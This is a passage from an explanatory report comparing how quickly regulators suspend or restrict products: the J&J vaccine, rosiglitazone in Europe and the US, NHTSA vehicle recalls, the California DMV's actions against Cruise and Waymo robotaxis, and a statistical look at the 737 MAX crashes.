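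Even six cases were significant because the combination of clots and low platelets is very unusual, and European regulators had just linked it to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which also uses an adenovirus to deliver its genetic material. Acting quickly also mattered because doctors needed to recognise the condition. They often treat clots with heparin, which could make it worse.

The pause was a recommendation, but nearly all vaccination sites followed it. It lasted ten days. In that time, known cases rose to 15 among nearly eight million people, and three of them were fatal. The rate roughly doubled, to about 1.9 per million, presumably in part because doctors now knew what to look for.

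The CDC then weighed the risk of clotting against the vaccine's benefits for women under 50, the group with the most clotting cases. A million doses would cause about seven cases of clotting and prevent about 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from Covid-19. On 23 April the agencies lifted the pause and added a warning. The CDC's comparison assumed that women who didn't get this vaccine would get none. Most Americans could get Pfizer's or Moderna's instead, and Johnson & Johnson's had made up less than 5% of US doses, so a longer pause would have caused fewer deaths than the figures imply.

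The FDA adopted a similar view a year later. By then it had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths, and on 5 May 2022 it limited the vaccine to adults who couldn't take another or would otherwise go unvaccinated. The risk had risen to about 3.2 cases per million doses, but it probably mattered more that other vaccines had become easier to get. The FDA revoked the authorization in June 2023 at the company's request.

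### Why temporary permission is easier to end

| Product | Permission | First warning | Action | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Emergency | European regulators announce a review, 9 April 2021 | Recommended pause, 13 April 2021 | 4 |
| Hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 | Emergency | FDA heart warning, 24 April 2020 | Revocation, 15 June 2020 | 52 |
| Two antibody treatments | Emergency | Omicron named, 26 November 2021 | Restriction, 24 January 2022 | 59 |
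| Ixchiq | Accelerated approval | Pause for people over 60, 9 May 2025 | Licence suspension, 22 August 2025 | 105 |
| Elevidys | Full and accelerated approval | First liver death reported, 18 March 2025 | Request to stop shipments, 18 July 2025 | 122 |
| Phenformin | Full approval | Advisers recommend removal, October 1976 | Suspension, 25 July 1977 | About 280 |
| Makena | Accelerated approval | Confirmatory trial fails, 8 March 2019 | Withdrawal, 6 April 2023 | 1,490 |

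The three emergency authorizations come first in the table, but its starting dates are debatable. A man in Johnson & Johnson's trial had a similar clot in October 2020, and investigators decided at the time that the vaccine hadn't caused it. Counting from his illness would lengthen the Johnson & Johnson interval from four days to six months. Scientists were also watching Covid-19 products more closely than almost any medicine in history, which would have sped up decisions under any legal regime.

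Even so, the law helps explain the difference. The benefit of a product with an emergency authorization was only probable to begin with, so one good trial or a set of laboratory tests can be enough to end the authorization.

Officials also have less need to defend their earlier decision, because everyone expects an emergency authorization to end. And patients had not spent years relying on these products, as some had with phenformin.

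Makena's approval was also conditional, but the drug took longer to remove than any other product in the table. Its maker could demand a hearing and keep selling the drug until the FDA had considered the results, which the holder of an emergency authorization cannot do. A maker's right to keep selling during a dispute seems to delay removal more than the strength of the original evidence does.

The same freedom lets officials end an authorization for reasons other than new evidence of harm. On 27 August 2025 the FDA revoked the remaining emergency authorizations for Covid-19 vaccines. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Health Secretary, presented this as fulfilling a promise to end the emergency, and said that people who wanted a vaccine could still get one. On the same day the FDA approved updated vaccines for everyone aged 65 and over, but for younger people only if a medical condition put them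 at higher risk.

Children under five lost access to Pfizer's vaccine, which had only an emergency authorization for their age group. Moderna's had full approval from the age of six months, but only for children at higher risk. Parents of a healthy two-year-old now needed a doctor willing to prescribe a vaccine outside its approved use. Paediatricians objected most strongly, and the American Academy of Pediatrics, which recommended vaccination for all children under two, condemned the change.

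## Why did Europe suspend rosiglitazone while the United States restricted it?

On 23 September 2010 Europe's medicines regulator, the EMA, recommended suspending rosiglitazone, a diabetes pill sold as Avandia, because it might cause heart attacks. The same day the FDA kept the drug on the US market under tight restrictions. The two agencies had largely the same studies and interpreted them similarly. They disagreed mainly about whether any patients still needed rosiglitazone, and whether doctors would prescribe it only to those patients.

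### Why lower blood sugar counted as a benefit

Rosiglitazone makes the body respond better to insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. The FDA approved it in 1999 and the European Commission in 2000, because it reduced blood sugar in trials. It became the world's top-selling diabetes pill, according to WBUR's *U.S. Restricts, E.U. Bans Controversial Diabetes Pill* (2010).

High blood sugar causes symptoms and, over years, damages small blood vessels in the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Regulators therefore accepted a drop in HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar over several weeks, as evidence that a drug helps. In *Rosiglitazone*, a commentary by European regulators, Blind, Dunder and colleagues (2010) concede that high blood sugar was much more weakly linked to heart attacks and strokes. Yet cardiovascular disease causes more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes, so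 a drug could lower blood sugar and win approval while doing more harm than good.

Nissen (2013), in *Rosiglitazone*, recalls that the drug raised "bad" cholesterol by 18.6% in the trials before approval. Patients taking it also had 1.8 times the rate of events caused by poor blood supply to the heart, though the 95% interval ran from 0.9 to 3.6. The FDA approved rosiglitazone as a first treatment. European regulators allowed it only after another drug had failed or proved unsuitable, barred it for patients with heart failure, and required the manufacturer, now GlaxoSmithKline, to run a long trial of its effects on the heart.

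### The 2007 meta-analysis

In 2006 the company gave regulators its own analysis of 42 trials. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for AVAGLIM* (2010), 1.99% of patients on rosiglitazone had heart problems caused by poor blood supply, compared with 1.51% of the other patients. European regulators added this finding to the drug's product information that September.

The public controversy began in May 2007, when Nissen and Wolski published a similar analysis, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*. They found many of the 42 trials they analysed on a website where GlaxoSmithKline had been obliged to post its results. Across the trials, the 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone had 86 heart attacks, and the 12,283 on other drugs or a placebo had 72.

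These combined figures slightly favour rosiglitazone: 0.55% of its users had a heart attack, against 0.59% of the others. But the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. One of the longest put twice as many patients on other drugs as on rosiglitazone, which presumably added many heart attacks to the comparison group. Nissen and Wolski avoided this problem by comparing the groups within each trial and then combining the results. They calculated an odds ratio of 1.43, meaning the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98. For death from cardiovascular causes the ratio was 1.64, but the interval of 0.98 to 2.74 just included 1, which means no effect.

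Most of the trials were short and weren't designed to study the heart. Few had independent experts check the diagnoses. Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that, with only 158 heart attacks in all, reclassifying a handful could have changed the result.

They also left out six trials in which nobody had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, because an odds ratio can't be calculated from two zeros. *Rosiglitazone* (Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari, 2009) included 12 such trials by measuring the difference in risk instead of the odds ratio. The increase in heart attacks was then no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). But when the paper went back to odds ratios and kept only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference between the groups, the increases in both heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths were significant.

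A trial in which nobody had a heart attack provides almost no information about whether a drug multiplies the risk, but it shows that the risk was small to begin with. Friedrich and colleagues used the cleaner comparisons, included the trials without heart attacks, and estimated 210 extra heart attacks per 100,000 patients. The interval ran from 10 to 410, so the harm could have been trivial or serious.

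Uneven dropout rates are another source of doubt. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes 54 rosiglitazone trials from the FDA's 2010 review. In 66% of them, the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group than in the rosiglitazone group. Researchers may therefore have had less time to observe heart attacks in the comparison group, which would make rosiglitazone look worse than it was.

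The FDA was divided over how to respond. In October 2007 its drug safety office argued that rosiglitazone should be removed from the market because the possible harm was serious enough to outweigh the doubts. The office that approves new drugs wanted stronger warnings instead. Janet Woodcock, head of the FDA's drug centre, chose the warnings. The agency also required a new trial, TIDE, to compare rosiglitazone directly with pioglitazone, the only similar drug on the market.

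*The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA* (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012) concludes that rosiglitazone would have left the US market in 2007 if the decision had belonged to the FDA's safety office. This fits Carpenter's argument that an office is reluctant to re-examine drugs it has approved, but the approving office may simply have found the evidence too weak.

### RECORD and the Medicare study

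RECORD, the trial that European regulators had demanded, reported its final results in 2009. It followed 4,447 patients for an average of 5.5 years. All were already taking one of two standard diabetes drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea. Half added rosiglitazone, and the other half combined the two standard drugs. In the rosiglitazone group, 321 patients were hospitalized or died from cardiovascular causes, compared with 323 in the other group.

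That didn't settle whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attack. The heart attack rate was 1.14 times as high on the drug, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.63, which includes both no effect and the 43% increase reported in 2007. Heart failure, a known risk of the drug, was about twice as common.

The trial's conduct was also in dispute. Patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. The experts who judged each suspected heart attack didn't know, but they could judge only the cases the trial's doctors sent them. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, said the agency would have rejected the design if it had seen the plan beforehand.

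Two more studies appeared on 28 June 2010. David Graham, the FDA scientist who had criticised the agency before the Senate, led one of them, a study of 227,571 people aged 65 or over in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. Those who started on rosiglitazone had more strokes, heart failure and deaths than those who started on pioglitazone. Their combined rate of heart attack, stroke, heart failure and death was 18% higher. But doctors had chosen which drug each patient got, and the researchers had no data on smoking.

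Nissen and Wolski published an update of their analysis the same day. Rosiglitazone looked bad in both studies, but for different reasons. The Medicare study found no clear increase in heart attacks (a ratio of 1.06, with an interval of 0.96 to 1.18). The update found more heart attacks (1.28) but almost no increase in cardiovascular deaths (1.03). The results may differ partly because the Medicare study compared rosiglitazone with pioglitazone, while the update compared it with a mixture of placebos and other drugs.

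An FDA advisory panel of 33 experts met in July. Three voted to leave rosiglitazone's label alone, seven to change only the label, ten to add warnings and restrict access, and 12 to remove the drug. No option had a majority, but 22 members wanted at least restricted access. The panel agreed much more on how the drug compared with its alternative, pioglitazone. Twenty-one members thought rosiglitazone was significantly riskier for the heart, and three didn't.

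### Two decisions on one day

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Suspension | Restricted prescribing |
| New patients | None | Those whom other drugs couldn't control and who rejected pioglitazone for medical reasons |
| Existing patients | Review by a doctor and a change of treatment | Could continue if they seemed to benefit and acknowledged the risk |
| View of the heart risk | Increased, though modestly | Uncertain but not refuted |
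| Return condition | Convincing data identifying patients whose benefits outweigh the risks | No fixed condition; FDA orders a re-examination of RECORD |
| What followed | Approval expired in 2015, still suspended | FDA lifts the restrictions in 2013 |

The European suspension wasn't immediate. The European Medicines Agency (2010) expected the drug to become unavailable "within the next few months". Kenny's *The final chapter in the rosiglitazone story* gives 21 October as the withdrawal date in Britain, and the European Commission made the suspension binding on 3 December.

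### Law, doubt or a good substitute?

Margaret Hamburg, then head of the FDA, said the US and European agencies had reached similar conclusions about safety but acted differently because their legal powers differed. European regulators can suspend a medicine if its risks outweigh its benefits, while a contested US withdrawal, like Makena's, can require a hearing. Since 2007 the FDA had also been able to impose binding limits on prescribing, which was quicker than withdrawal.

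But European regulators also had a milder option. In September 2010 GlaxoSmithKline proposed limiting who could prescribe rosiglitazone and allowing it only in combination with metformin, but the EMA's committee rejected this as unworkable. The two agencies disagreed about medicine as well as law. Pouwels and van Grootheest add that the FDA's decision implied that the drug's benefits exceeded its risks for some patients, while the EMA could find no such group.

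Different attitudes to uncertain data explain less than one might expect. Woodcock said there was "considerable uncertainty about this signal and whether or not it is valid". In an internal memorandum quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve*, she called the evidence "not robust or consistent" but added that nothing reliable refuted it. Blind and colleagues similarly describe the evidence as conflicting but impossible to refute. The European committee was somewhat more convinced and called both June studies robust. Still, the two agencies' estimates of p, the probability that the harm was real in the rule p × h > c, were probably close.

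The two regulators disagreed more about c, the harm to patients of losing the drug. The EMA's advisers found that rosiglitazone had no unique benefit over pioglitazone, and newer kinds of diabetes drug had also reached the market. On that view c was close to zero, so a modest suspicion of harm was enough to justify suspension. Sidney Wolfe, of the consumer group that had petitioned against phenformin in 1977, made much the same argument for a US ban in *FDA’s Decision Not to Take Diabetes Drug Avandia Off the Market*.

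In *Regulatory Action on Rosiglitazone* (2010), FDA leaders Woodcock, Sharfstein and Hamburg replied that some people with severe diabetes couldn't control it with other drugs and couldn't take pioglitazone. The agency was also investigating whether pioglitazone caused bladder cancer, so relying on it alone carried a risk. These are reasonable grounds for keeping rosiglitazone for a few patients, but poor grounds for letting existing users continue even if they could have switched.

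European regulators had already tried restrictions. In August 2010 the EMA checked British medical records and found that about 8% of rosiglitazone users had a heart condition that the label said ruled out the drug. Another 9% had other forms of coronary disease. Its committee concluded that more warnings wouldn't help, particularly since nearly everyone with type 2 diabetes has a raised risk of heart disease. The FDA had mostly relied on warnings until then, so it could still try requiring doctors to document that each patient qualified.

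By September, neither agency had decisive evidence to wait for. RECORD was finished, and in July the FDA had stopped TIDE from enrolling new patients after 1,332 of a planned 16,000 had joined. The European committee doubted that TIDE would still produce the expected answer. The FDA ended the trial in September because it could no longer justify giving participants rosiglitazone. Ending it removed the best chance of finding out whether rosiglitazone was more dangerous than pioglitazone, and made Europe's condition for lifting the suspension very hard to meet.

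### Troglitazone

Troglitazone, an older drug of the same type, also stayed on the market longer in the United States than in Europe. It caused rare but sometimes fatal liver damage. Its British seller withdrew it in December 1997, about two months after launch. In the United States, the FDA added warnings and recommended regular liver tests, and the drug remained on sale until March 2000.

By then American doctors could prescribe pioglitazone and rosiglitazone, two newer drugs that lowered blood sugar in the same way without the same danger to the liver. US law on withdrawing drugs hadn't changed much since 1997, but patients had less to lose if troglitazone was withdrawn, which supports the explanation based on substitutes. The comparison is imperfect because reports of liver failure had also accumulated. Doctors can also recognise liver failure caused by a drug in a single patient more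 easily than they can tell which of many heart attacks among people with diabetes a drug has caused.

### What later evidence can settle

Researchers at the Duke Clinical Research Institute re-examined RECORD for the FDA and confirmed its original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. The FDA lifted its restrictions in late 2013. The review could find heart attacks that the trial's doctors had failed to report. But those doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone, which may have influenced whom they sent to hospital, and the review couldn't correct for that. RECORD also had not compared rosiglitazone with pioglitazone, and the European decision depended heavily on that comparison.

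Later evidence was less favourable to the drug. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used individual records for 21,156 patients in 33 trials. An NHS summary of the results describes a higher cardiovascular risk, especially of heart failure. The researchers found more heart attacks with rosiglitazone in every analysis, but the strength of the evidence varied, and the effect shrank when they added trials for which they had only summary figures.

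So it remains unclear how many heart attacks rosiglitazone caused, if any, but the 2010 decisions can be judged without knowing. Europe's suspension was a sensible precaution on the evidence available, because most patients would have lost little by switching to an equally effective drug, even if rosiglitazone had proved harmless to the heart. The US restriction was also defensible if enough patients had no alternative, but the FDA's leaders didn't estimate how many such patients there were.

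The timing of the European decision is harder to defend. In March 2010 the EMA's committee found that rosiglitazone's benefits still outweighed its risks and recommended renewing its approval for five years. Six months later it recommended suspension, after two studies with conflicting findings about the drug's effects. The finding that doctors were ignoring the label was a better reason to reverse its position, but the agency could have checked prescriptions well before August 2010.

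## How long does it take to stop the sale or use of a defective vehicle?

NHTSA usually needs months or years to establish that a vehicle is defective, and even after a recall most owners keep driving until a dealer can do the repair. A state regulator can act much faster when a company needs its permit to operate, because it can suspend that permit. In October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took a fleet of driverless taxis off the road 22 days after one of them dragged a pedestrian.

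### From complaint to recall order

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation starts with complaints. In 2019 it received 75,267 from consumers, of which 32,482 needed a closer look. Staff rate each possible defect by severity and frequency, and score it against the others they are considering. The office's leaders discuss the worst ones at a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting, and the director decides whether to investigate. The office opened 88 investigations in 2019.

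The first stage is normally a preliminary evaluation, in which investigators ask the manufacturer for data. According to NHTSA slides, the manufacturer has six weeks to reply. If the data are worrying, the office begins an engineering analysis, in which it tests parts, inspects vehicles and surveys owners. If it finds a defect and the manufacturer won't act, a panel of NHTSA experts may review the work before the office sends a letter requesting a recall. If the manufacturer still refuses, the agency can make an initial decision and then a final one.

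*NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, compared NHTSA's targets with its record.

| Type of investigation | Target | Average for 2018–2019 sample | Average for 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 days | 296 days |
| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 days | 307 days (one case) |
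| Recall query, which checks an earlier recall | 120 days | 488 days | None sampled |
| Petition from the public | 120 days | 339 days | 175 days (one case) |

The office missed its target in 26 of the 27 earlier investigations and seven of the eight later ones. The true durations are longer than the auditors' figures, because 11 of the earlier investigations and four of the later ones were still open when the auditors counted. This also overstates the improvement in 2021, since the newer investigations had been open for less time.

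Staff blamed the delays on the volume of correspondence, slow exchanges with manufacturers and the time it took to word petition rejections tactfully. The office had grown from 54 to 88 employees between 2016 and 2021 without opening more investigations. The targets dated from 2011, and NHTSA agreed to consider whether they were realistic.

These figures leave out the time before an investigation opens, which can be just as long. The auditors picked ten of the highest-priority issues under review in September 2021. More than eight months later, the office was still reviewing five of them and hadn't opened an investigation. The average age of the issues was 771 days. In another case, the office decided not to investigate because it expected the manufacturer to act soon. Four months later, the manufacturer had not acted and couldn't recall its conversation with the office.

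### Why most recalls are voluntary

Manufacturers started 997 US recalls in 2025, 88% of them without an NHTSA investigation, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*. The rest followed an investigation, but NHTSA did not order them. A manufacturer risks a fine if it hides a known defect, and if it acts first, it can propose which vehicles to recall and how to repair them. NHTSA also has reason to settle rather than prove its case again in court. But negotiation takes time, and the auditors listed the wish to keep good relations with manufacturers as one cause of delay.

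On 29 April 2026, NHTSA issued its first recall order in decades, for replacement air bag inflators marked with the name of a Chinese company, DTN. The inflators, metal canisters that fill an air bag with gas, had exploded in 12 crashes, killing ten drivers and severely injuring two. NHTSA's *Final Decision* made it illegal to sell or import them from that day. DTN suggested that the parts were counterfeit, but NHTSA replied that it didn't need to know who had made them to find them defective.

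This was quick by NHTSA's standards. The agency skipped the preliminary evaluation, gave the public 15 days to comment and finished 190 days after opening the investigation. But it had received the first complaint on 16 June 2023, nearly three years before the order, and eight of the ten drivers died after that date.

The order couldn't remove inflators already in cars. Importers had probably brought them in illegally, so NHTSA had no list of affected vehicles. Daily Voice's *11 Killed By Banned Air Bag Inflators, Feds Say* (2026) reported that another driver died in Dallas on 27 August 2026.

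### GM's ignition switches

General Motors (GM) took more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. A knock or a heavy key ring could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering, and the air bags might not inflate in a crash.

GM engineers noticed a problem with the ignition switch in 2001, while developing the Saturn Ion. In 2005, after complaints about the Chevrolet Cobalt, the company rejected a redesign and told dealers to advise customers to lighten their key rings. An engineer approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number, which made it much harder for others at GM to work out why older cars behaved differently.

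In September 2007, the head of NHTSA's defects assessment division proposed investigating why air bags in Cobalts and Ions had failed to inflate, citing 29 complaints and four fatal crashes. His colleagues decided that the numbers didn't stand out from those of similar cars, and the agency declined to investigate. It declined again in 2010. By then it also had a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a 2006 crash that linked the air bags' failure to the key's position.

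GM began its recall on 7 February 2014, more than six years after that proposal, and eventually extended it to about 2.6 million cars worldwide. A compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM paid NHTSA $35 million, then the maximum fine, for reporting the defect late. GM had withheld information, but an audit ordered after the recall also found weaknesses in NHTSA's data analysis, staff training and use of its powers over manufacturers, according to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015).

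The recall didn't take the cars off the road either. Dealers had no replacement switches until April 2014, and GM told owners to drive with only the key on the key ring. That month a federal judge in Texas refused to order GM to tell owners to stop driving their cars, and left the question to NHTSA.

Most recalled cars stay in use for similar reasons. Their owners need them to get to work, parts can be scarce, and recall letters often don't reach people who bought a car second-hand. About 67 million air bags made by another company, Takata, are under recall. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* describes a December 2026 proposal for states to check for unrepaired recalls when owners register, inspect or transfer a car.

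### ARC's air bag inflators

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of inflators designed by ARC Automotive on 13 July 2015, after two had exploded in crashes. A Canadian driver died in July 2016, and the agency began an engineering analysis the next month. It didn't request a recall until 27 April 2023, more than six years after that analysis began.

ARC refused two weeks later. It called the seven explosions on US roads "random 'one-off' manufacturing anomalies" and said small recalls of particular production batches had dealt with them. NHTSA thought the fault lay in a welding process common to all the inflators, which could leave loose metal that blocked the gas or a weld too weak to hold. In the Federal Register (2024) it confirmed its initial decision that about 51 million inflators, in some 49 million vehicles, were defective. Inflators outside the recalled batches had continued to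 explode, and some that exploded came from batches that had passed testing.

The seven explosions among 51 million inflators understate the danger, because an inflator can explode only when its air bag deploys. If one in 20 had deployed, for example, there would have been about one explosion per 360,000 deployments. Even so, NHTSA acknowledged that the "overwhelming majority" of the inflators would work properly.

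Car manufacturers objected that inflators differed between models and factories, and several manufacturers had never had one explode from the supposed cause. TTNews' *NHTSA Retreats From Massive ARC Air Bag Recall* reported that NHTSA decided in December 2024 to investigate further. The investigation, by then more than ten years old, appears to have still been pending when Sidley wrote about the DTN order in 2026.

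### Tesla Autopilot and repair by software

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA opened an investigation on 13 August 2021, after 11 crashes at scenes with emergency vehicles, all involving Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control. It moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022. On 12 December 2023, 851 days after the investigation began, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent the cars new software with more prominent alerts and stricter checks on the driver's attention.

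A software update can reach most cars within days, without parts or a dealer visit, but it is harder to tell whether it has worked. An engineer can test a new ignition switch on a bench, but the Autopilot update was meant to change drivers' behavior, so the evidence had to come from the road. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy. The agency soon counted 20 crashes involving updated cars, and noted that part of the remedy was optional and that drivers could easily reverse it.

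Tesla could also have switched Autopilot off remotely during the investigation, and owners could still have driven their cars. NHTSA couldn't order that without first completing the process for a recall order. Tesla maintained that Autopilot prevented crashes, but its comparisons didn't properly account for drivers using Autopilot mostly on safer roads. If Tesla was right, switching Autopilot off would have led to more deaths.

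### Cruise and the suspended permit

Cruise, owned mostly by GM, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, because its software hadn't detected that she was underneath.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said the staff showed a video that ended at the first stop and didn't mention the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded later that staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise told the officials what they had missed.

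The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, on the grounds that the vehicles weren't safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV hadn't suspended the permits after its first meeting with Cruise, so the crash as first described evidently wasn't enough to justify a suspension. It's impossible to tell whether the dragging would have been enough if Cruise had disclosed it properly.

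Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension. On 7 November it recalled 950 of them for a software update, but it never resumed its driverless taxi service, which GM stopped funding in December 2024.

### Waymo's freeway ban

In November 2026 the DMV used its authority over permits to bar the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, from California's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, three of the cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction-zone problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

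Days later Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the company's whole fleet (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo had already recalled 3,871 cars in June because they might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed (Tuoi Tre News, *Waymo to recall over 3,800 robotaxis*, 2026), but that recall evidently hadn't solved the problem. NHTSA is also examining whether another Waymo update, meant to stop the cars from illegally passing school buses, worked (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026).

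### Why permits work faster

| Product | First warning | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM ignition switches | NHTSA official proposes an investigation, September 2007 | Recall, 7 February 2014 | Over 6 years |
| ARC inflators | Investigation opens, 13 July 2015 | No final decision by spring 2026 | Over 10 years |
| DTN inflators | First complaint, 16 June 2023 | Sales ban, 29 April 2026 | 1,048 days |
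| Tesla Autopilot | Investigation opens, 13 August 2021 | Recall, 12 December 2023 | 851 days |
| Waymo on freeways | First construction-zone recall, June 2026 | Freeway ban, November 2026 | About 5 months |
| Cruise | Crash, 2 October 2023 | Permit suspension, 24 October 2023 | 22 days |

Cruise and Waymo needed California's permission to operate, and the DMV could withdraw it if it judged the cars unsafe. The DMV didn't have to prove a defect, hold a hearing first or work out a repair. NHTSA had no such permission to withdraw when Tesla put its Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The agency opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified the car, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Opening the inquiry didn't stop the service. NHTSA chose a type of inquiry called an audit query,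 and the audit queries in the auditors' 2018–2019 sample had been open for an average of 1,053 days.

The time needed also depends on who owns the vehicles. Cruise could call in its own cars overnight, whereas GM had to reach millions of drivers. The permit cases also look slower if they are counted from an earlier event. In August 2023, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. The suspension came 68 days after that collision.

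### Is slower action proportionate?

Vehicle defects usually kill at low rates per mile, so perhaps regulators can act more slowly on cars than on aircraft. If the 2.6 million cars with GM's defective switches each covered 12,000 miles a year for seven years, the 124 deaths amount to about 0.06 per 100 million miles. The overall US road death rate in those years was between 1.1 and 1.5, so the switch added perhaps 5% to the usual risk of dying on the road.

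On those figures, ordering the cars off the road would have been a mistake under the rule p × h > c. Replacing each car with a rental at $30 a day would have cost about $550 million a week (c). The 124 deaths, spread over roughly nine years and valued at $10 million each, come to less than $3 million a week (h).

But that does not justify the delay in repairing the cars. If each repair cost $100, fixing every car would have cost $260 million, about a fifth of the value placed on the lives lost. An early recall would have covered fewer cars and prevented most of the deaths.

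The argument is stronger for ARC. Replacing 51 million inflators at $100 each would cost $5.1 billion and, at the same value per life, would have to prevent about 500 deaths to be worthwhile, ignoring injuries. The inflators had killed two people in the United States and Canada by the end of 2024. NHTSA says the law "does not allow such a defect to go unaddressed", whatever the cost, but its hesitation is easier to defend than its failure to decide either way.

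Driverless taxis are different because nobody can yet be sure that their death rate is low. Human drivers in the United States travel roughly 80 million miles for each death, but Cruise's cars had covered only about five million without a driver. Cruise estimated that a crash like the one in October could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Suspending Cruise's permits also caused the public little inconvenience, since passengers in San Francisco could take another taxi.

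## Must a regulator know why a product fails before suspending it?

The law doesn't require a regulator to know why a product fails before suspending it in an emergency. The FAA grounded the 787 without knowing why its batteries had failed, and European regulators suspended rosiglitazone without proof that it caused heart attacks or an explanation of how it could. The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX referred only to "the possibility of a shared cause". A regulator might still be wise to wait for an explanation.

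A failure mechanism is the chain of causes by which a product does harm. A statistical signal is a larger number of harmful events than expected, without a known cause. Regulators have acted, or failed to act, when they had evidence of one or both.

| What the regulator knew | Cases | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism, but no injuries | Antibody treatments that omicron escaped in the laboratory | Restricted |
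| Failures or injuries, but no mechanism | 787, MD-11, rosiglitazone | Aircraft grounded; drug suspended in Europe, restricted in the US |
| Both | 737 MAX after its first crash, phenformin, Ixchiq | MAX kept flying; phenformin and Ixchiq suspended |

So a known mechanism is neither necessary for a suspension nor enough to bring one about.

### Telling a signal from bad luck

Even a well-designed airliner can crash, so a regulator that doesn't know why a new type crashed has to estimate how unlikely its crash record would be for an ordinary type. Suppose the new type has made 500,000 flights, and airliners in general have 0.2 fatal crashes per million flights. An ordinary type would average 0.1 fatal crashes over 500,000 flights, or about one crash for every ten such types.

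The Poisson distribution, which describes rare and independent events, turns this average into probabilities. If the average is μ, the chance of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). With μ = 0.1, the chance of no crash is 90.5% and the chance of exactly one is 9.0%. That leaves a 9.5% chance of at least one crash and a 0.5% chance of at least two. One crash would be bad luck of an ordinary kind, but two would be hard to put down to luck.

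Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2019) lists 51 fatal accidents from 2009 to 2018, when the world's airliners made roughly 260 million flights, so a rate of 0.2 per million is about right. It also gives the MAX a rate of 4.90 lost aircraft per million departures by the end of 2018. Only one MAX had been lost by then, so the model must have made about 204,000 flights. Cranky Flier's *In Defense of Not Grounding the 737 MAX* (2019) estimated 25,000 flights a month. Subtracting November and December at that rate leaves about 150,000 flights at the time of the Lion Air crash. By the same method, the rate of 7.12 in Boeing's 2021 edition implies about 280,000 flights, nearly all of them before the grounding.

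But people were watching other aircraft too. Boeing's 2019 list has 36 types, and if each has a 3% chance of an unlucky crash, the chance that at least one type has one is about 67%. For n types that each have a probability q of such a crash, the chance is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The table gives this for all 36 types and for the six that had made fewer than a million flights.

| | Flights | Average for an ordinary type | Crashes | Chance of at least that many | In at least one of 6 new types | In at least one of 36 types |
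|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 150,000 | 0.03 | 1 | 3% | 16% | 66% |
| March 2019 | 280,000 | 0.056 | 2 | 0.15% | 0.9% | 5% |

The six new types are probably the fairer comparison, since most of the others had completed their first few hundred thousand flights long before. Either way, the Lion Air crash alone was weak statistical evidence against the MAX, and the second crash was much stronger, even after allowing for all 36 types.

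These results depend on the number of flights, which people outside Boeing didn't know in March 2019. KING 5, a Seattle television station, reported 650,000. With that figure, the chance of two crashes rises from 0.15% to 0.8%, and the chance that at least one of 36 types would have two crashes by coincidence rises to 24%. A regulator could reasonably have hesitated over those odds. The results also depend on the baseline. The previous generation of 737s had only 0.08 fatal losses per million flights. At that rate, and with the earlier, lower flight count, the chance of two MAX crashes was about 1 in 4,000.

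### What uneventful flights are worth

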